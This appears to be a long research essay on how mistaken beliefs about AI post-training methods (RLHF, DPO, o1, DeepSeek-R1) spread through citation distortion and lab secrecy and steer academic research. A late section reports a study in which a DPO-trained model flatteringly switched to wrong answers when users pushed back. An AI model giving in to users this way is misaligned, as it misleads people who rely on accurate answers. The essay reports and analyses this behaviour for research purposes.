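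In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) measured this for one medical claim, that in the muscle disease inclusion body myositis, muscle fibers produce β amyloid and are damaged by it. β amyloid is a protein best known for its role in Alzheimer's disease. Greenberg found 242 English-language papers in PubMed that addressed the claim, with 675 citations between them.

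Only ten of the cited papers contained experimental data bearing directly on the claim. Four, all from the same laboratory, supported it and received 94% of the 214 citations to such data. The other six weakened or contradicted it and received 6%. Three of those six came from independent laboratories, which examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected muscle fibers in 28 of the patients and at most five in each of the others, although a typical sample contains thousands of fibers.

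Papers without data on the claim did much to spread it. Greenberg counted citation paths, which are chains of papers linked by citations about the claim. By 2007 there were 220,553 supportive paths and 28 critical ones. One review article lay on 63% of all paths, and four reviews by one research group lay on 95%. Each new citation can add many paths, so these totals make the imbalance look larger than it was. Of the individual citations, 636 were supportive and 21 were critical.

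Authors also stated some claims more confidently as they repeated them. One paper had suggested that certain deposits "may represent early changes", and a later paper cited it for the unhedged claim that the deposits come before other damage. Nine of the 37 citations for this claim about timing led to papers that did not discuss it.

The six stories contain similar mistakes, including Roitman's use of the o1 system card as support for process rewards and the unhedged abstract of Zeng and colleagues' roadmap. The R1 story is closer to what Greenberg calls citation diversion, in which an author cites the right document but changes its meaning. In the muscle disease literature, three papers cited a study as confirming the claim, although it had found none of the protein in three of its five patients and only a few affected fibers in the other two. Those three citations grew into 7,848 supportive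 paths.

Citation bias varies in strength. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes much the same pattern in 51 studies of lung surgery for patients whose bowel cancer has spread, where an article questioning the operation received only two citations. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects* reports a weaker bias in research on the chemical bisphenol A, where papers that reported harm to health were 1.5 times as likely to be cited as those that did not.

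The comparison with post-training has limits. Greenberg could count the sources that medical papers list, but many tutorials and course pages cite nothing. There is no comparable count for the six stories, so the parallels rest on individual examples. Authors writing about the muscle disease also ignored published contrary data, whereas no contrary paper existed for o1 because only OpenAI had the relevant facts.

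### Know-how that papers leave out

In the 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser. None succeeded from written descriptions alone. The laboratories that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built the laser. Collins concluded that part of the necessary knowledge was tacit, meaning that even those who had it could not fully write it down.

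Post-training involves knowledge of this kind. On Interconnects, Lambert said that organizations ask him for advice on their recipes, but he could not help much without spending twenty hours a week on the details. He thought that even a fully documented recipe was hard to modify and study. As an example of what reports leave unclear, Timbers noted that the developers of Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 both change the sampling temperature during reinforcement learning, but one team says to start high and go low, and the other says the opposite. Each may be right about its own model, and a third team would have to experiment to find out which works for theirs.

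Missing know-how probably also helped DPO's reputation, since PPO did well in Xu and colleagues' tests only after careful tuning.

Tacit knowledge doesn't explain the beliefs about o1, however, because OpenAI could say in one sentence whether it had used tree search in training. It doesn't explain the confusion about R1 either, since the names and order of the stages are easy to write down and DeepSeek did so. Collins's work is more useful for understanding why a team can know a recipe and still fail to reproduce its results.

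### Where secrecy matters and where it doesn't

Secrecy explains much of the o1 story, but not why people misdescribed R1 or why Chavez overlooked the RLHF stage in Nemotron 3 Super. In the latter two cases, the correct information was in a long technical document, but a shorter, simpler version spread more widely.

Disclosure still helps, because it lets people correct mistakes. Anyone who doubts that R1's training involved supervised data can look up its four training stages, but no published source settles whether OpenAI used process rewards to train o1.

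The stories also differ in how quickly a correction came. Janus corrected the post about text-davinci-002 within weeks. The claim was about one model and one method, so a single document could refute it, and OpenAI soon supplied one. Lambert was just as open about changing his mind on o1, but he had no official document to point to, which may be one reason the belief in process rewards survived.

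"DPO replaced RLHF" and "RLHF is dead" are harder to correct because they are not about any particular model. If someone points to a recipe that still uses human preferences, a defender can reply that the claim was only about the general trend, or only about PPO. The claim about Claude is specific enough to test, and Anthropic could settle it for its newest models by publishing which kinds of feedback it used.

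### How much developers disclose

The most systematic measure of disclosure is an annual index by researchers at Stanford and other universities. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. The drop does not prove that companies became less open by that amount, because only nine indicators stayed the same and the researchers deliberately made several others stricter. A clearer sign of reduced cooperation is that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report on themselves, down from 74% the year before (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

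Two of the indicators are directly about recipes. They measure whether a company discloses all the stages of a model's development and whether it explains what each stage trains the model to do. According to Wan and colleagues, roughly half of the companies disclosed this information, fewer than in earlier editions. Seven of the 13 named the capabilities they targeted in post-training, and only IBM released code for training its model. Across all 34 indicators on how companies build their models, including those on data and computing power, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three points.

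The index covers much more than training methods, so a company's total score is a poor guide to what outsiders know about its post-training. DeepSeek scored only 32 when assessed on R1, whose recipe is unusually well documented, because it lost points on other subjects, such as how people use the model. Its low score is therefore compatible with Lambert's claim on Interconnects that Chinese labs were much more willing than others to share fine technical details. NVIDIA, which has published some of the most detailed recipes, declined to take part.

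The index is also dated, since it assessed the models that were current in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) provides a more recent but narrower check. None of the 16 notable open releases it examined included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires, so people can download a model without knowing what its developer trained it on.

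### Why developers withhold details

Some of the reasons for secrecy are legitimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists protecting intellectual property, competitive advantage and model security as reasons for not describing training data. It adds that secrecy can hide problems, such as the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage openness about data, and mention that Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion.

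These explanations are mainly about data, but they partly apply to post-training methods. Publishing the full method could help a competitor or reveal whose models had supplied the training examples. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave competition and safety as reasons for leaving out the training method.

Companies also gave less serious reasons for not taking part in the index. One said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its staff were too busy. IBM scored 95 and earned every point on how it built its model. Wan and colleagues conclude that openness depends heavily on a company's own priorities. IBM's example is persuasive where the law is concerned, since IBM faces the same copyright rules as its American competitors. It is less persuasive about competition, because IBM doesn't make the most capable models and may have less to lose by describing its methods.

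Outsiders usually cannot tell which reason applies, or whether there is anything to hide. On Interconnects, Timbers suggested that the largest labs might not mention the delta learning approach to preference data because they had no need for it. Lambert added, "Or they don't tell us." Experiments can rarely settle such questions because independent researchers cannot afford to repeat the work. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

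## How such beliefs affect what outside researchers study

Outside researchers can rarely observe how a leading lab trains its models, so their beliefs about what the labs use, true or false, may influence what they study. Someone who believes that labs have switched to DPO may write a paper on DPO, and someone who believes that o1 relied on tree search may build search trees.

The o1 example is documented, since Qin and colleagues built their replication around search trees after deciding that o1's published reasoning resembled a search tree. Few other papers give such clear evidence, because researchers seldom explain how they chose a topic. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) come close in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, where they justify comparing five public DPO datasets partly by writing, without citing a source, that proprietary models "leverage vast undisclosed DPO corpora". But this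 belief may have played no part in their decision, because open developers train on these datasets, which made the comparison worthwhile anyway.

### Other reasons to choose a topic

Limited computing power alone could make DPO popular, since a university group can run it on a few GPUs. On Interconnects, Lambert said that people who get computing power are "way more likely to succeed as academics and researchers", which he called a horrible equilibrium. Researchers without much computing power have good reason to choose a method that needs little of it, whatever they think OpenAI does.

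Ready-made code makes this research even easier. Once a training library includes DPO, a researcher can create a variant by replacing the few lines that calculate the loss. The result is also easy to publish because it comes with a new formula, a new name and a set of standard benchmark scores.

Researchers may also study DPO because they find it interesting. It raises real questions, such as whether it needs a reference model and how mislabeled pairs affect it. Taste also influences what they study. Lambert expects that DPO would work on answers checked by a program, but called the idea "intellectually less appealing".

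### The many variants of DPO

If belief affects the choice of topic, research on variants of DPO is a good place to look, because it grew quickly while people were saying that DPO had replaced RLHF. A variant usually keeps the preference pairs and changes the loss. IPO, for example, uses a squared loss, where $h_\theta$ is again the log-ratio between the model in training and the reference model:

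$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \Big(h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the IPO loss is zero when the margin between the two log-ratios is 5. The earlier example has exactly this margin, since the simple explanation of the moon landing had a log-ratio of +2 and the technical one −3. IPO would stop widening the margin at that point, whereas DPO would continue. Other variants make larger changes. SimPO drops the reference model and compares the average log-probability per token, and KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad.

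*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) has the closest thing to a count of methods by year. It lists 20 methods, dating DPO to 2023 and all 19 variants to 2024. Li chose them for an experiment, so the list is not exhaustive. The dates are also rough. Li dates IPO to 2024, when a conference published it, but *PORT* (Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid, 2024) cites it as a 2023 paper.

Surveys of the field show a similar pattern. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, October 2024) reviewed DPO's theory, variants, datasets and applications only 17 months after the original DPO paper. Another survey with the same main title (2025) followed five months later and described itself as the first comprehensive analysis focused on DPO. Geng and Lambert's slides label 2023 to 2024 "Algorithm Zoo".

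Most of these variants appeared after Zephyr, Mixtral and Ng's letter had made DPO famous, which fits the hypothesis. But by then researchers also had working code and evidence that DPO could produce good open models, so we can't tell from the dates which of these mattered.

### A controlled test of 20 methods

Li tested all 20 methods under the same conditions, starting from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct. The preference pairs came from the model's own answers to 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions. Li trained the model five times with each method, for 100 runs, and measured its accuracy on 1,319 test problems. The table shows some of the results.

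| Method | Average accuracy | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4% | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.5% | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8% | | |
| AlphaPO | 41.7% | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

Eleven variants had a higher average than DPO and eight had a lower one. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good. Researchers often treat a p-value below 0.05 as significant, but Li made 19 comparisons. If all the variants were equal to DPO and the tests were independent, there would be a 62% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. Li therefore divided the threshold by 19, to about 0.0026. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO at that threshold, and it was worse.

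Li's experiment was too small to support the conclusion that changes to the loss bring negligible gains and that people can safely use plain DPO. It could not rule out ORPO's four-point lead, which would be valuable if real. Li writes that five runs per method give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, but DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across runs. With that much variation, detecting a one-point gain that reliably at Li's threshold would take more than a hundred runs per method.

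A bug also gave many of the runs the same data order regardless of the random seed. For 12 of the 20 methods, all five runs ended with identical losses, which is hard to reconcile with the published accuracies, since those vary between runs for every method. Li later fixed the bug and repeated five methods with three seeds each. The ranking held, but IPO now led DPO by 3.2 points, several times the variation between runs. This makes it doubtful that IPO is "no better than DPO".

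Li, the sole author, used one family of models and the variants' default settings. Tuning each variant or using a larger model could have changed their order. In a separate comparison at 7 billion parameters, SimPO went from worst to best, scoring 85.8% against DPO's 83.9%. The size of the differences also depends on the test. At 1.5 billion parameters, five training methods differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K but by only 0.5 points on harder competition problems.

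### Effort spent on losses, scale and data

Li ranks a developer's choices by their effect on accuracy. Model size accounts for about 50 points, the general type of training for about 10, using online instead of offline data for about 9, and the loss function for about 1. If this is right, researchers put a great deal of work into the loss function, which matters least of the four.

The order is plausible, but the numbers are rough. The figure for model size matches DPO's rise from 34.0% with 0.5 billion parameters to 83.9% with 7 billion, but Li tested the smallest model with a different prompt. Accuracy fell to 14.4% at 3 billion parameters, mainly because that model put its answers in the wrong format. Before training, that model scored 10.7% under strict grading and 62.9% when the grader accepted other formats. The figure for the loss function looks too low, since SimPO and KTO differed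 by 5.6 points in the largest model.

The comparison is also a little unfair to the researchers, because most of the gain from size comes from Alibaba's pretraining, and a university group cannot study a much larger model if it lacks the hardware to run one.

Li also recommends investing in better data, but held the data fixed, so the evidence for this has to come from other experiments. Ivison and colleagues had found that the choice of preference dataset moved a model's average score by more than nine points. Djuhera and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on five datasets and got average scores from 50.2 to 54.0, compared with 50.1 before DPO. They also checked the labels with a reward model, which scored the chosen answer higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs in four of the five datasets. By removing poor examples and combining the rest, they built a dataset that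 was 30% smaller than the best of the five and gave better results on key benchmarks.

A group with a few GPUs can do this kind of work. All of Li's roughly 240 training runs cost about $705, and controlled comparisons were affordable in 2024. Limited computing power therefore doesn't fully explain the preference for new losses. A new method probably also makes a more attractive paper than a test of other people's methods.

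Li points to the same pattern in earlier work on generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce images by training one network to fool another. Researchers proposed many variants of the GAN loss, but a controlled 2018 study by Lucic and colleagues found that most were no better than the original. GAN research was largely public, so loss functions can multiply without any belief about secret recipes. DPO's fame in industry may have attracted more people to the subject, but the ordinary incentives of research could have produced most of these papers without it.

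### Reinforcement learning on Qwen models

After DeepSeek-R1, many outside researchers turned to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They had good reason to think it mattered, because DeepSeek had published the method. But they concentrated on one family of models, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which made some of their conclusions unreliable.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the usual reward with increasingly useless ones. They measured accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, where the model started at 49.4%. The examples refer to the baker's rolls problem, whose correct answer is 19.

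| What earns the reward | Example | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 19 | 29.1 |
| The most common of 64 earlier answers | 19, if most were right | 27.1 |
| A chosen wrong answer | 21 | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | Any answer, half the time | 21.4 |
| An answer in a box | Any number, if boxed | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss, which contain no information about mathematics, produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B also improved with every reward tested, by between 13.2 and 34.4 points. Results differed for models from other families. OLMo2-7B gained 15.5 points from correct rewards and nothing substantial from the rest. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct gained at most 7.4 points, and one of the weaker rewards lowered its score by 11.5.

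Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to a habit they call code reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math often writes a short Python program for a problem and predicts the output without running it. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without it. Training with useless rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. Lambert, a co-author, writes in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that much of what the training does on these models is help them use code reasoning more often.

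But the habit can't explain the whole gain. If answers with and without code had each kept their original accuracy, the rise in code use from 65% to 90% would have added only about 8 points, so at least one kind must also have become more accurate.

Random rewards should, on average, push a model equally toward and away from each answer, so it is also puzzling that they push it in any consistent direction. In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability, often to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. With those limits, a token with a probability of 2% cannot go above 2.4% in one update, while a token at 90% has an upper limit of 108%, which it can never reach. Clipping therefore holds back rare choices more than common ones, so a model's existing tendencies can grow stronger even when the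 rewards are random.

### The dispute over the random rewards

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) later attributed the gains mainly to contamination, meaning that Qwen had seen the test problems in pretraining. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while Llama 3.1 8B could reconstruct 3.8%. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave Qwen steady gains. Shao and colleagues' own results are also consistent with contamination. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the others changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

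*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that useless rewards make the model retrieve stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the contamination account because none of the sources it drew training problems from are listed for Qwen2.5-Math. That is a fair point about the problems used in reinforcement learning, but the model may still have seen the test problems before.

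Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question how *Spurious Rewards* and other recent papers measured models' performance before training. They argue that a model trained to reason better should at least beat the original model given a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no further training. If a poor prompt lowered the original score, some of the apparent gain could come from learning the expected format.

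*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports an experiment that gave random rewards on prompts made of random tokens. The results for OLMo 2 depended sharply on whether the prompts also included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The results also depended on the starting model. *Checking the Checkers* concludes that the cause is still unresolved, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping.

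A researcher who tests a new reward only on Qwen can easily mistake a property of Qwen for a property of the reward. Shao and colleagues called Qwen the "de facto choice" for this research and listed ten recent papers that based their conclusions largely on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They repeated two published methods on other models, one that rewards the majority answer on test problems and one that trains on a single example. Both worked consistently on Qwen but often failed on the other models.

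Convenience probably explains this dependence on Qwen better than beliefs about closed labs do. Qwen models are free, come in convenient sizes and are good at mathematics, and using the same model as earlier papers makes results easier to compare. Li's study of DPO variants also used only Qwen. Beliefs about what labs do may still explain why people studied reinforcement learning.

### Papers about outdated models

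*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measures a related gap, between the models that researchers evaluate and the best ones available. The audit found 18,574 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that evaluated language models, in fields such as medicine, law and education. It compared the tested models with the strongest public model of the time on the Epoch AI Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a scale on which GPT-5 scores 150.

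In the median paper, the tested model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about four points a year. The researchers had to estimate most of the testing dates, and among the 746 scored papers that reported a testing date, the median gap was only 3.5 points. These papers may be more careful than average, or the estimated dates may overstate the gap in the others.

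An estimated 52.5% of abstracts stated conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested. Some accounts of DPO similarly generalized from open models to the whole industry.

Gringras and Salahshoor stress that they do not know why researchers chose the models they did, but mention publication delays and lack of access as possible reasons. Neither involves a mistaken belief, so research on post-training could fall behind the labs for the same reasons even if every researcher knew exactly what the labs were doing.

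### When outside work is useful anyway

Outside researchers can do useful work without copying the labs, and DPO suits small teams. Lahlou and colleagues used it to improve the reasoning of Falcon2-11B with no data beyond GSM8K's training problems. In one version, they created wrong answers by replacing digits at random, so that "4 × 12 = 48" might become "7 × 30 = 15". DPO on pairs of correct and altered answers raised the model's GSM8K score from 55.4% after SFT to 58.9%, and its score on a harder algebra test from 30.7% to 35.0%. They found that plain DPO worked better than KTO and ORPO.

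In another version, a weaker model wrote the rejected answers. A year later, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) took this idea further in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. In their simplest experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model initially wrote an average of 5.9 sections with bold headings per answer. Fine-tuning on answers with three sections reduced the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which three sections were preferred to two raised it to 81.1, and almost every word became a heading. When they reversed the preference, the average fell to 1.1.

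Geng and colleagues then applied delta learning to a full recipe. Ai2 had built Tülu 3's preference data with large models and paid roughly $10,000 for GPT-4o to judge the answers. Geng and colleagues instead always labeled a 3-billion-parameter model's answer as better than a 1.5-billion-parameter model's, without judging either. The resulting model matched the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 in average score across 11 benchmarks.

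Ai2 then used the method in Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues had found that more fine-tuning on answers from Qwen3-32B made their reasoning model worse, but that using the same kind of answers as the preferred responses in DPO pairs improved it. In the 7-billion-parameter Think model, this DPO stage raised the AIME 2025 score from 57.6 to 62.7 and the score on a programming test from 67.8 to 75.1, though it slightly lowered scores on an easier mathematics test and on instruction following.

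Some of the idea's inventors worked at Ai2, which made it easier to adopt there, but the case still shows that research on an unfashionable method can enter a large open recipe. Ettinger and colleagues write that most recent projects on reasoning models had left out preference training because earlier work presented it mainly as a way to match human values. If they are right, a belief about the method's purpose kept other researchers from trying it. However, they offer this explanation as background and did not ask those researchers why they left the method out.

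Results from isolated experiments don't always carry over to a full training recipe. Geng and Lambert note that researchers study preference training separately, although in practice the stages interact. They describe cases where the weaker of two SFT models became much better than the other after DPO. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) also reports mixed results with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. If one model writes all the preferred answers and another writes all the rejected ones, the student can learn irrelevant differences between them.

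### Blaming the wrong training stage

In safety research, a mistaken belief about training can do more harm than leading to an unnecessary paper. If researchers blame the wrong stage for a harmful behavior, they may try to fix a part of the training process that did not cause it. People who blamed RLHF for text-davinci-002's narrow answers made this kind of mistake, though without serious consequences.

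Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied a more serious behavior in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct. They asked 1,000 factual questions that the model answered correctly, then objected with remarks such as "Are you sure?" or "I think you are wrong." The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO, and the rate remained stable through RLVR.

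Language models wrote and ranked the answers used to train this model, so the common explanation that human raters reward flattery doesn't fit it, though it may be true of other models. The researchers traced the behavior mainly to the delta learning pairs. Qwen3-32B, which wrote the preferred answers, gave in to users 22.5 times as often as the model that wrote the rejected ones. DPO on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, which fell to 0.6% when the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

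The pairs looked harmless. Only 11 examples in the dataset had a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model wrongly giving in. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious examples didn't solve the problem, because the signal was spread thinly across the data.

Several natural remedies would therefore not have addressed the cause. A team that blamed reinforcement learning would have changed a stage that had almost no effect on the rate. Hiring better human raters would not have helped, because the dataset didn't use any. Changing the loss would not have helped either. Blank and colleagues tried six alternatives to DPO, including IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO, and all of them produced at least as much of the behavior. They suggest that the two responses in each pair should come from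 models that give in at similar rates.

The sycophancy rate more than doubled only when the researchers retrained Tülu 3 with delta learning pairs. In the official Tülu 3, which also went through DPO, the rate fell slightly at that stage. Concluding that DPO makes models sycophantic would therefore turn this result into a new folk narrative. The finding is also limited to models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and to one kind of factual question.

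Blank and colleagues could locate the cause because Ai2 had published the data and a checkpoint for every stage. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can trace causes this way for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. A researcher who relies instead on a popular account of how those models learned may design a careful experiment around the wrong cause. No study has measured how often this happens.

### How to test the hypothesis

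A study could separate belief from its rivals by using the fact that they predict different timing.

| Explanation | When research on a method should increase |
|---|---|
| Belief about labs | After a credible report that a lab uses it, even without new tools |
| Limited computing power | When the method becomes cheaper to run |
| Ready-made code | After a common training library adds it |
| Easy publication | When reviewers start accepting small changes tested on standard benchmarks |
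| Scientific interest | After a new theory or an unexplained result |

The best test of this effect would be a disclosure that changed what researchers believed but gave them nothing else. DeepSeek-R1 is a poor choice because its release also gave them a working model and strong evidence that the method was effective. Lambert argued in an article that o1 did not use search, and he provided no new tools, but R1 followed a month later, so the effects of the two would be hard to separate. Anthropic's 2024 account of character training is a better candidate. Little academic work followed for more than a year, which suggests that knowing what a lab does is not enough to prompt research if researchers lack a way to study it.

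For each disclosure, the researchers would count new preprints per month on the method it named, $T$, and on a comparison method, $C$, that needs similar computing power and code. They would then calculate

$$\text{effect} = \log\frac{T_{\text{after}}}{T_{\text{before}}} - \log\frac{C_{\text{after}}}{C_{\text{before}}}$$

Suppose papers on the disclosed method rise from 20 to 40 a month and papers on the comparison method rise from 20 to 30. The effect is $\log 2 - \log 1.5$, or about 0.29, which means a third more papers than if the disclosed method had grown at the same rate as the comparison. The two methods should have followed similar trends before the disclosure, and the study would need many disclosures, since any single one could coincide with another event that affects the number of papers. Project start dates would be better than publication dates, because a paper may appear months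 after its authors chose the topic.

An experiment could test more directly whether belief affects which projects researchers choose. Researchers would choose between short project proposals that vary at random in how much computing power they need, whether code exists and how novel they are. Some proposals would include an instruction to assume that a leading lab uses the method. If that instruction made researchers more likely to choose otherwise identical projects, belief would have an effect of its own. Survey choices may differ from what researchers would spend a year on, so the organizers could offer real computing time for some of the chosen projects.
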